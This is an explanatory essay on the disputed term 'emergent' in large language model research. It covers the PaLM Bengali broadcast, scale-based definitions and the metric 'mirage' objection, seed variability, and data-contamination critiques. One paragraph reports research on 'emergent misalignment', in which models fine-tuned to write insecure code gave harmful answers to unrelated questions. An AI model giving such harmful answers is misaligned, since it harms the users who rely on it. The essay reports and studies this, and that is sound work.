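# What "emergent" means in research on large language models: the dispute over the term

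## Four things people mean when they call an ability emergent

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Since about 2021, researchers have called some of these models' abilities "emergent". The word comes from the study of complex systems, where it describes behaviour, such as that of an ant colony, that is hard to work out from the parts alone. It has at least four meanings in writing about LLMs. People call an ability emergent because only larger models have it, because nobody trained the model for it, because it surprised developers or observers, or because the network has reorganised internally in a way that allows a simpler description of the network. These are separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

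### The Bengali demonstration

On 16 April 2023, the American television programme *60 Minutes* ran a report on AI at Google that mixed several of these meanings. According to CBS News' transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023), the correspondent Scott Pelley called emergent properties the most mysterious issue in AI and said that some systems "are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". His example was a Google program that had adapted "on its own" when prompted in Bengali, a language "it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, added that with very little prompting the program could "now translate all of Bengali". Quartz repeated the story as fact, reporting that a Google system had taught itself Bengali.

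A CBS spokesperson confirmed to The Daily Beast that the program was PaLM, a model Google had presented a year earlier. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had previously co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out on Twitter that Google had trained PaLM on Bengali. Google's paper on PaLM lists Bengali at 0.026% of the training data, as BuzzFeed News reported. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) puts the total at 780 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so the Bengali share comes to about 203 million. The Daily Beast gave a slightly lower figure, roughly 194 million.

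Jason Post, a Google spokesperson, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. Post said Google had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, but not to translate between them or answer questions, and that it had "learned these emergent capabilities on its own". This claim is narrower than Pelley's, and better. But Pichai (2022), Google's chief executive, had gone further at the company's developer conference in May 2022, saying that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences paired with their translations.

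Briakou and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, searched the training data for this kind of material in 44 languages. Their software tagged the language of each token to find documents that mixed English with another language, then compared the sentences in those documents for similar meaning. It identified 43,046 parallel texts for Bengali. Some of these will be false matches, but the search also ignored any translation shorter than a sentence. The researchers concluded that for translation none of the 44 languages was truly new to the model, which contradicts Pichai's statement.

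In *Written Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitchell (2024) returned to the episode and blamed both the media and corporate communications for misleading the public. Mitchell also said that AI researchers do not agree that any behaviour of these systems is emergent, and are still trying to define the term.

Pelley and Manyika made at least four claims between them. The first, that the model had no training in the language, is false. The second, that it acquired translation without instruction, depends on what counts as instruction. The third, that nobody expected this, is about Google's staff more than about PaLM. The fourth, that nobody quite understands how it happened, is about what goes on inside the network. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes in an explainer that no scientific definition of emergence ever included systems "teaching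 themselves".

### How a model comes by an ability

An LLM's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how the network turns input text into a prediction. A large model has billions of them, and they start out random. During training, an algorithm feeds the network text, compares its prediction for each next token with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. The training loss measures the remaining error. For a single token, it is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0 when that probability is 100% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Developers track the average loss across tokens.

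Scale means the size of a model or of its training, measured in parameters, training data or computation. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes how regularly loss falls as all three grow together. Loss follows a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, across several orders of magnitude. A company can therefore estimate a model's loss before paying to train it, but it can't use the same line to predict how the model will do on a particular benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a metric, the rule that turns answers into a score. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is much harder to predict than a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of everything the model might produce, and performance on it can change quickly while the average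 changes smoothly.

After training, users steer the model through the prompt, the text they give it. In few-shot prompting, they put a few worked examples before the real question. Pichai's demonstration used two questions in Bengali with answers in Bengali and English, after which PaLM could name, in Bengali, popular pizza toppings in New York. In-context learning means doing a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Manyika's small amount of prompting was of this kind. It elicited an ability from a model that had already been trained on two hundred million tokens of Bengali.

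### The four senses and their origins

Four senses cover most of what people mean by "emergent", though other writers, including Anna Rogers and Sasha Luccioni (2024), divide the word's uses differently.

The oldest of the four is the mechanism sense, in which an ability is emergent if the network has formed a simpler internal organisation that explains and predicts the behaviour without reference to individual weights. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), traces the idea to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different" and a 1982 paper by John Hopfield. Anderson argued that we cannot work out how large aggregates of particles behave by extrapolating from a few, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". Hopfield applied the idea to networks of simple artificial neurons, where a memory is a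 stable pattern of the whole network and can be recovered from part of that pattern. *Large Language Models and Emergence*, by Krakauer, Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell (2025), turns this tradition into a requirement for LLM research that the reorganised system support a new, often smaller description, much as temperature and pressure describe a gas without mentioning its molecules. Showing emergence in this sense requires evidence from inside the network, so a test score alone is not enough.

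The untrained sense is the one used in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a long Stanford report that calls behaviour emergent when it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". The report describes the recent history of AI as a steady growth in emergence. With machine learning, systems learned how to perform a task from examples instead of following programmers' rules. With deep learning, they also learned which features of the data to rely on. With GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, an entire way of performing tasks emerged. The report describes this ability, in-context learning, as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise".

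Whether PaLM was trained to translate Bengali depends on what "trained for" means. Nobody set translation as the goal of training or assembled a dataset for it, so in that sense Post was right. But the training text did contain tens of thousands of examples of the task. To test how much such examples matter, Briakou and colleagues trained small versions of PaLM with the detected translation pairs removed. At one billion parameters, translation into English from well-resourced languages such as French and German fell by 7.4 points on BLEU, a hundred-point score of overlap with a human translation. At eight billion parameters, the drop was only two or three points. These results are not for Bengali, and they are consistent with the view that bigger models rely less on ready-made examples. They do show that nobody can be sure an ability is "untrained" without checking the training data.

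Within months, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, rejected the Stanford definition in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021). He argued that it describes self-organising systems, which tend to produce emergence, better than it describes emergence itself. He took the word to mean a qualitative change that comes from varying a quantity. This meaning also covers things that are neither trained nor designed, such as ice melting as the temperature rises. A few months later, his *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022) specified scale as the quantity and reserved "phase transition" for sharp changes, so a gradual change could still be emergent.

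The scale sense comes from this idea. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave it the definition most researchers now cite, which is that an ability is emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but ...". People who use the scale sense usually mean a sudden rise that nobody could have extrapolated, and critics dispute whether the suddenness comes from the models or from the metric. To support such a claim, researchers have to test a family of models of different sizes, but they don't need to examine the training data. Rishi Bommasani, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Percy Liang co-wrote the papers behind both definitions, so the two don't belong to rival camps, and Wei and colleagues concede that emergence "can be reasonably interpreted in many different ways".

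In the surprise sense, an ability is emergent if its developers or observers did not expect it. The central contrast in the paper by Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, is between a loss that developers can forecast and specific capabilities that they cannot. The paper covers both abrupt gains with scale and surprises that can arise from a single finished model. Because an LLM accepts any input, its makers may not know what it can do until someone tries the right one. The makers of the game *AI Dungeon* had fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further on new data) for fantasy role-play, and players found that they could get it to discuss any topic. Judging by Manyika's "we discovered", PaLM's Bengali was a surprise of this second kind. Confirming this would require a record of what Google's researchers had expected beforehand, which the broadcast did not provide.

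### Where the senses come apart

In-context learning helps explain how the senses of "emergent" became confused with one another. It was much stronger in GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, than in GPT-2, with 1.5 billion. OpenAI had not specifically trained for it, and it was unexpected. A researcher writing in 2021 could therefore call it emergent without choosing among these senses. Other abilities fit some of the senses but not others, so a writer has to choose which one to use.

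Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities includes eight-digit addition with a "scratchpad", a technique in which developers fine-tune a model to write out the intermediate steps of a sum. The ability is emergent in the scale sense because the technique helps only in models with about 40 million parameters or more. It can hardly be emergent in the untrained sense, since the developers trained the model to do addition this way.

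In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on the narrow task of writing insecure code began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this "emergent misalignment". Berti and colleagues list such results among the harmful behaviours of LLMs. "Emergent" here means that nobody trained for or expected the broad effect. The definition doesn't involve comparing small models with large ones, so showing that every jump with scale is an artefact of the metric would not affect this finding.

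An ability can be surprising even if it improves without a sudden jump. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported a doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, a little under five doublings. The trend is fairly regular, but growth has sped up. According to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 and growth has since reached about tenfold a year, which would cut the doubling time from seven or eight months to under four. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds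 a speed-up in several measures, around the time in 2024 when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Progress can surprise people even when it doesn't look like an ability appearing from nothing. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026; they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) and the general public did worst, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. So if "emergent" means surprising, the same progress was emergent for superforecasters but not for company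 leaders. In an earlier example from CSET, forecasters in 2021 badly underestimated how LLMs would perform on certain tasks by 2022, but their predictions a year later for 2023 were much more accurate.

CSET also points out that, in the complex-systems sense, every ability a neural network attains is emergent, because people design only the network's simple structure and its training algorithm. Nobody programs in the rule that "bring" takes an object, yet a trained LLM follows it. In this sense, grammar is as emergent as translation from Bengali, so the term doesn't distinguish some abilities from others. Krakauer and colleagues start from the same tradition but set a much stricter standard. A behaviour must be hard to derive from the parts, and there must also be a simpler description that predicts it. Researchers who wanted to separate some LLM abilities from the rest needed a test that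 was narrower than CSET's and easier to run than Krakauer and colleagues', and most chose to compare smaller models with larger ones.

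## The case for defining emergence by scale, and the objection from metrics

### What the full definition requires

Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They also required that scores stay close to the level of random guessing until models reach some critical size and then rise well above it, and that nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models.

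People often quote only the defining sentence, which, as CSET points out, mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability. Taken alone, it would make a professional basketball player's skills emergent, because the player didn't have them at age five. Wei and colleagues clearly did not mean to include such gradual gains. Later writers have sometimes added suddenness to the definition themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Wei and colleagues for abilities that appear "suddenly", then adds that critics contest the suddenness.

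Wei and colleagues also wrote that emergent abilities are absent from smaller models and "thus" cannot be predicted by extrapolation. This follows only if the smaller models score at chance, because extrapolating from a flat line predicts no improvement. If their scores are low but already rising with scale, extrapolation might work well.

Three-digit addition is the usual example. In figures that Berti and colleagues repeat from Ganguli and colleagues' paper, a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging at 13 billion, so a model can count as having the ability while getting 92% of additions wrong. The 1% is already above chance, since a random guess would be right about one time in a thousand. Most of the rise came between 13 and 175 billion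 parameters, with no model in between, so it is unclear how abrupt it was.

Addition is one of many cases. Jason Wei listed 137 in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. The best example in support of the definition may be Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at any size. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM then scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without that change, which showed that the conclusion drawn from the smaller models was wrong, though reasonable.

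### The objection from metrics

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the sudden jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose the correct answer is five tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Exact match gives credit only if all five are right, which happens with probability *p*⁵. Token edit distance is the smallest number of token substitutions, additions and deletions needed to correct the answer. If the model's only errors are substitutions, the average distance is 5(1 − *p*).

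| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected token errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 77% | 0.25 |

Exact match makes the first model look nearly incapable and the third look competent, but edit distance shows that the first already gets half the tokens right. The loss on a token is −log *p*, so exact match on an answer of *L* tokens is roughly e raised to the power −*L* × loss. If training loss falls smoothly as a power law, exact match stays close to zero for a while and then rises steeply, and the effect is stronger for longer answers.

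Small test sets make the rise look even sharper. A model that gets each token right 20% of the time will produce a correct five-token answer about once in 3,000 attempts. It will almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions, so a researcher may conclude that it lacks the ability.

The same reasoning applies roughly to three-digit addition. If each answer had three digits and the model got each digit right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Plotted against the logarithm of model size, the rise from 43% to 93% is no steeper than the rise from 22% to 43%.

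Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scores jumped on answers of four or five digits, while edit distance improved smoothly on the same outputs. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. They also found that over 92% of the abilities Wei had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks, appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives one point if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability and zero otherwise, so a small change in probability can raise the score from zero to one. When they rescored some of these tasks for Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

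This is good evidence that a jump in exact match doesn't imply a jump in the underlying probabilities, but weaker evidence that LLMs have no real jumps. The arithmetic tests included no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so they could not rule out an abrupt change in that range. Berti and colleagues also count only three tasks in the LaMDA comparison.

### Replies to the objection

Jason Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often need exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but he argued that any scheme for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. This defends exact match as a measure of usefulness, which Schaeffer and colleagues had not disputed, but it doesn't show that anything changed abruptly inside the model.

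Wei's other main reply is more damaging to the objection because it points to tasks that jump even under metrics that give partial credit. On transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, for example, the loss on the correct answer has a large kink at the model size where scores begin to rise sharply. Berti and colleagues add French–English translation, which jumps on BLEU. That case is less convincing, because BLEU rewards runs of up to four matching words and so is partly all-or-nothing, like exact match. This property of BLEU can't explain the kink in the loss.

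Wei also doubted that anyone could use smooth metrics to predict when exact-match scores would rise sharply. As CSET notes, Schaeffer and colleagues chose their metrics after the jumps were known. Other researchers have since tried to forecast such jumps using models that still score at chance, as in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). If such methods work, an ability could be impossible to predict by simple extrapolation, as the definition requires, and still be predictable by other means.

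Berti and colleagues argue that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. If a model adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724, it has made one token error but is wrong by 7,000. They are right, though exact match also ignores the size of an error. The objection matters less to the main argument, which requires only that the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly. Berti and colleagues also point out that the graphs of exact match with extra test data use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a very large gain, from under 10% to nearly 100%, look gentle.

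Their last complaint is about the emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps. It divides the range of scores by the median change between neighbouring model sizes (strictly, by the square root of the median squared change). According to Berti and colleagues, the cutoff was 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a range of 85 and steps of 5, 10 and 70, so the emergence score is 85 ÷ 10 = 8.5. Most people would call the last step a jump, but the emergence score is far below the cutoff. The complaint doesn't affect the 92% figure, which came from Wei's hand-labelled list and didn't depend on the cutoff.

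### Two ways to repair the definition

Soon after the objection appeared, the machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho tried to state in *Defining emergence* what a claim of sudden change should include. Cho's definitions have three variables: *x*, the quantity researchers vary, such as the number of parameters; *y*, the quantity they measure, such as accuracy; and *z*, everything they don't control, such as the random starting weights. "Weak subjective emergence" means that the average of *y* over *z* changes at least δ faster at some point *x*′ than at any point more than ε away from it.

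In practice, researchers would train several models at each size, average their scores and look for the largest change between neighbouring sizes. That change counts as emergence if it exceeds every other change by the chosen margin. "Strong subjective emergence" requires the same result under a whole set of reasonable transformations of *x* and *y*, such as replacing accuracy with its logarithm.

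If we treat each single model's result as an average, the addition figures illustrate the difference between the weak and strong tests. Accuracy rose by 7 points and then by 72, so the jump passes the weak test with any margin up to 65 points. On a logarithmic scale the two steps are almost equal, since accuracy grew eightfold and then tenfold. The apparent jump depends on the choice of scale, so it fails the strong test for any sizeable margin.

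Cho calls both versions subjective because someone has to choose the metric, the margins and the transformations. The transformations are especially difficult to choose. Cho suggests allowing all monotonic ones, meaning those that preserve order, but every continuous curve that always rises has a monotonic transformation that straightens it. The strong version is therefore very demanding, since only a completely flat stretch or a break in the curve would remain under every such transformation. This is also why it matters whether small models score exactly at chance or slightly above it.

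The other proposed fix defines emergence by training loss instead of size. Size alone is an awkward measure. In Wei and colleagues' table, the ability to do well on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, emerges at 280 billion parameters for Google DeepMind's Gopher and at 70 billion for its later model Chinchilla, though the two took about the same amount of computation to train. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, therefore defines an ability as emergent if models with higher training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

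According to Berti and colleagues, Du's team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on twelve tasks at many points during training. On four of the tasks, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value and then rose sharply. Models of different sizes scored about the same at the same loss. The jumps on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam persisted when the team used two metrics that give partial credit, the Brier score and the probability assigned to the correct option.

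Defining emergence by a loss threshold, without treating model size as the cause, explains why a small model trained for longer can match a larger one. But loss is comparable only between models that use the same tokens and are tested on the same text. Berti and colleagues also cite work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models had matching loss but very different abilities after further training on a new language. A loss threshold found in one setting may therefore not apply in another.

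### Repeated training runs and large populations of models

Most graphs of emergence show one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many small models from scratch at each size, 250 for counting and 200 for addition. The models at each size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers.

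At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. A researcher who trained one model per size could therefore get a sudden jump or a fairly straight line, depending on luck. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs (those above 20% accuracy) mostly rose gradually. That share changed abruptly only at the bottom of the range, where no run succeeded below a minimum size of two attention heads per layer or three layers, but some did at that size.

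The split also appeared under a continuous metric based on the highest loss on any token in the answer, which counts against the view that partial credit always removes the discontinuity. Zhao and colleagues found something similar in real language models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and retrained 80 copies at each of two sizes on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. The copies with half a billion parameters split into a group near 0%, which had not learned to give answers in the required format, and a group at 25% or above, the level of random guessing. All the copies with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or better, so the jump was largely in learning to answer multiple-choice questions at all.

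These results suggest that the definition should refer to the chance that a training run produces an ability. "Smaller models lack it" may mean that no small model can learn the ability, or that most training runs of small models don't produce it. Cho's proposal to average over seeds would account for luck, but the average would hide that individual runs either succeed or fail. It is unclear how far this applies to the largest models, because they cost too much to train hundreds of times.

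The length of training also matters. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. On a task that required the model to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer rose sharply at a different point in each run. The rise came earlier, on average, in larger models. It never came in some runs of the smaller models, but it came in all ten runs at each size from 160 million parameters up. A comparison of finished models can therefore make an ability look absent at a given size when another random seed, or perhaps more training, would have produced it.

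Kun Sun and Rong Wang (2025) looked for jumps in score across thousands of models. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang used two snapshots of a public leaderboard, one with 1,186 models on six benchmarks and the other with 4,569 models on six harder ones. They fitted curves relating model size to score, allowing for differences in architecture, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve benchmarks. Scores rose, levelled off and sometimes fell, a pattern they call "gradual emergent abilities".

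That is evidence against treating jumps as a general law of how LLMs improve, but it is weaker evidence about any particular family of models. If different families improve suddenly at different sizes, pooling them will make the improvement look gradual, and the statistical method already fits smooth curves. The first snapshot also has few large models. *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024), an earlier analysis of that snapshot, reports that only a fifth of the models had more than about 13 billion parameters, the range where most of GPT-3's gain in addition occurred. Most were fine-tuned versions of other models, so they were not independent tests of scale. Sun and colleagues wrote that their findings did not necessarily negate emergence entirely.

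### Why "debunked" goes too far

According to CSET, the US House Science Committee wrote that the 2022 paper had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". Schaeffer and colleagues had made a more limited claim. Their abstract concludes that emergent abilities, which they define as sharp and unpredictable changes, "may not be a fundamental property of scaling AI models". They did not deny that larger models can do things smaller ones can't, which is all the one-sentence definition requires.

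Wei and colleagues also raised the metric problem before Schaeffer and colleagues did. They warned that exact match could hide gradual improvement, and reported that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks was already falling in models whose scores had not improved. They thought this explained emergence only in part, but Schaeffer and colleagues showed that it explains more than Wei and colleagues had thought.

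"Rigorous statistical analysis" is also an overstatement. Berti and colleagues point out that Schaeffer and colleagues judged by eye how well their mathematical model matched the GPT-3 results, without error bounds or statistical tests. The model also assumes that a network gets each token right or wrong independently of the rest, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is not true.

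## Rogers and Luccioni's critique and the charge of hype

Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen and Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face focused more on what researchers meant by "emergent" than on whether the jumps were real. In *Position* (2024), they examine five common claims about LLMs: that they are robust, that they get the best results on language tasks, that scale explains their success, that they are general-purpose technologies, and that they have emergent properties. They argue that each claim has many caveats, which researchers mention much less often than the claim itself, but they don't call all five false. They posted a first version in August 2023, four months after the *60 Minutes* broadcast, and published the final one at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in 2024.

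### Four definitions and the case against three of them

Rogers and Luccioni found at least four uses of "emergent" in research papers. Under their Definition 3.1, a property is emergent if the model has it without being explicitly trained for it. Under Definition 3.2, which is nearly the opposite, the model must have learned the property from its pre-training data, the general text it is trained on before any fine-tuning. Under Definition 3.3, which comes from Wei and colleagues, a property is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Definition 3.4 adds that the change must be sharp and unpredictable.

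They reject Definition 3.2 because learning from data is the expected outcome of training, so "learned properties" would do just as well. In a later lecture, Rogers (2025) suggested simply saying "machine learning".

Rogers and Luccioni object to Definition 3.3 on the grounds that small models can sometimes do the supposedly emergent task. They admit that researchers gave those models a lot of help, such as reformatted inputs, but reply that large models' few-shot scores also depend on carefully chosen prompts. Their stronger objection is that larger models have the capacity to absorb more of their training data, so we should expect them to do better if that data included material similar to the test. An ability could then meet Definition 3.3 just because the model learned it from the data.

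This doesn't make Definition 3.3 false, since an ability can be both learned from data and absent from small models. But it does mean a graph of score against size is no evidence that a model went beyond its data. Absence from small models is easy to confuse with going beyond the data. Wei said emergent abilities are notable partly because the trainer never explicitly specifies them. Wei also conceded that most tasks trivially meet the definition if the comparison includes small enough models, because a model with one or two parameters can only guess.

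On Definition 3.4, Rogers and Luccioni accept Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about metrics. They add that the same kind of jump appeared in a shallow autoencoder, a simple network that compresses and reconstructs its input, so the jump isn't specific to LLMs. They think the bigger problem is that researchers have tested too few model sizes. Many models had about 13 billion, 70 billion or more than 150 billion parameters, and Rogers and Luccioni expected sizes in between to show a smooth rise. Later experiments by Zhao and colleagues covered many sizes but support this only in part, because the most common result still jumped.

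Wei had already granted that a set of models close enough in size might give a smooth curve, but thought a large difference in predictability would remain. Developers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, while other behaviours were unpredictable even from models trained with half. Rogers and Luccioni reply that this comparison is unfair. The GPT-4 result comes from a report by OpenAI, whose developers knew the target evaluation in advance and had optimised specifically for predictable scaling, whereas the unpredictable behaviours come from BIG-Bench tests that nobody had planned for when training the models.

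They are right that preparation could explain much of the difference. Wei was also comparing a loss, which usually falls smoothly, with task scores, which often don't rise smoothly. But the reply doesn't make the unplanned abilities easier to predict. Anyone who tries a new model on a task its developers never considered is in the same position as the BIG-Bench researchers.

### No relevant data, or no knowledge of the data

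That leaves Definition 3.1, which Rogers and Luccioni split in two. Under Definition 3.5, a property is emergent if the model had no exposure to training data for it. Definition 3.6 also counts properties the model learned through explicit training without its developers realising.

Rogers and Luccioni barely take Definition 3.6 seriously. They write that if it is right, training an LLM is just an expensive way to find out what the web contains. Their example is ChatGPT's attempts at chess, which at the time produced plausible-looking but often illegal moves. This should not have surprised anyone, because the web contains a vast number of chess transcripts.

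Definition 3.5 is much more interesting, and it was also the most common of the four meanings of "emergent properties" in polls that Rogers described in July 2024. To prove that a model has an emergent property in this sense, researchers would have to show that nothing in the training data could have been the basis for its output. They can't do this for a commercial model whose data is secret. With an open model they can search the data, but Rogers and Luccioni knew of no method for determining how much evidence, and of what kind, a model needs to produce a given output. They concluded that there was no evidence for any emergent property in this sense, and called the idea a hypothesis, "if not wishful thinking".

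Writing fresh test questions doesn't solve the problem, because a new question can still closely resemble something in the training data. Rogers and Luccioni cite a 2021 study by Lewis and colleagues, which found that about 30% of the test questions in three popular benchmarks had near-duplicates in those benchmarks' own training sets, which are far smaller than an LLM's. Some relevant data may not be public. Until early 2023, OpenAI's default policy allowed it to train on what people submitted through its programming interface, including the trickiest test cases researchers had devised for GPT-3.

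Two studies from 2023 support their suspicion, though both concern models that are now old. Briakou and colleagues found more than 30 million translation pairs in PaLM's training data across the 44 languages they checked. One of the most frequent labels on these translations was the name of a language in English followed by a colon, such as "French:", the format most researchers were using to prompt LLMs for translations. PaLM's training data therefore included the usual test format as well as examples of the task.

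In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues argued that tests of emergent abilities often fail to separate those abilities from the effects of prompting techniques. According to Rogers and Luccioni, Lu and colleagues tested 18 models and attributed most of the supposedly emergent abilities to in-context learning. This shortens the list of emergent abilities, but in-context learning itself was the Stanford report's main example of emergence. To explain in-context learning, Rogers and Luccioni cite a 2022 study by Chan and colleagues, whose results suggest that a model learns in context only if its training sequences are structured like those in the test. So in-context learning also seems to depend on the training data, though more on its structure than its content.

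### Looking for the source of an answer

In the 2025 lecture, Rogers still saw no way, even for open models, to analyse the supporting evidence beyond obvious memorisation. Several groups have since made progress on training data attribution, the attempt to identify which training examples influenced an output.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) further trained nine open models on a corpus called FakeWiki, so that the researchers knew which document held the answer to each question. They then tested methods for ranking the documents by how well each supported the model's answer. The corpus included decoys that covered the same topic but lacked the crucial facts. The best existing method put the right document in its top ten 37.3% of the time, and their own did so 52.2% of the time.

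Other methods try to measure influence more directly. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adjusts a model in two opposite directions and compares the two versions' loss on the training examples. Its results agreed closely with those from models retrained from scratch, which is the most reliable check. But the amount of computation is still a problem for large models. The classical approach estimates what would happen if developers removed a training example, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that this calculation was intractable at its scale. The researchers instead looked for training passages that resembled the output, but Li and colleagues' decoys exploit that kind of resemblance. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) proposes building traceability into the network from the start, though linking its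 predictions to readable individual sources is still a goal.

These methods can show that an ability had support in the data and therefore fails Definition 3.5. They are much less useful for showing that an ability meets the definition. If a search finds the right document only half the time, failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

A more promising approach is to train a model on data that can't contain the relevant material. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They gave models of this kind a few Python functions as examples and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved some problems, and their performance improved slowly with size. But they did far worse than models of the same design trained on the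 modern web, and every correct answer was a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

This is probably the closest anyone has come to a direct test of Definition 3.5, and the result is modest. The examples in the prompt were relevant data, and people understood ciphers and subtraction well before 1931. Some later text also got past the filter, since the model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that talkie needs about 41% more bits to encode each byte of text from after its cutoff than from before it, so most later writing was evidently unfamiliar. But a small amount of leaked text about programming wouldn't noticeably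 change that average.

### A standard that no learner could meet

Rogers and Luccioni's argument is weakened because Definition 3.5 doesn't specify what counts as data "for" a property. Rogers's lecture illustrates the problem with GPT-3's ability to translate French. Would it be emergent if the training data had no word lists, no translated word lists, no parallel texts, or no French at all? No human or machine could pass the last test. But if only the exact answer must be absent from the training data, a model meets the definition whenever it correctly adds two numbers that never appeared together in that data.

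Rogers and Luccioni ask for proof that nothing in the data could have been the basis for an output, a standard that is almost impossible to meet. A student who learns algebra from a textbook and then solves a new equation would fail it too. Rogers and Luccioni could reply that this is a good reason to stop calling abilities emergent, and that what the student did is already called generalisation. In a survey of 220 language researchers and PhD students that Rogers presented in the lecture, most took "emergence" to mean roughly generalisation, and most didn't believe that LLMs had emergent properties.

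If so, the real disagreement is about how far models can generalise, and on that question the paper has aged badly. Its examples of weakness include addition mistakes and the illegal chess moves. Rogers and Luccioni also argued that an LLM's new knowledge must come from sources people create, so that "computation can only take us as far as the data goes". That is hard to reconcile with the mathematics that AI has produced in 2026.

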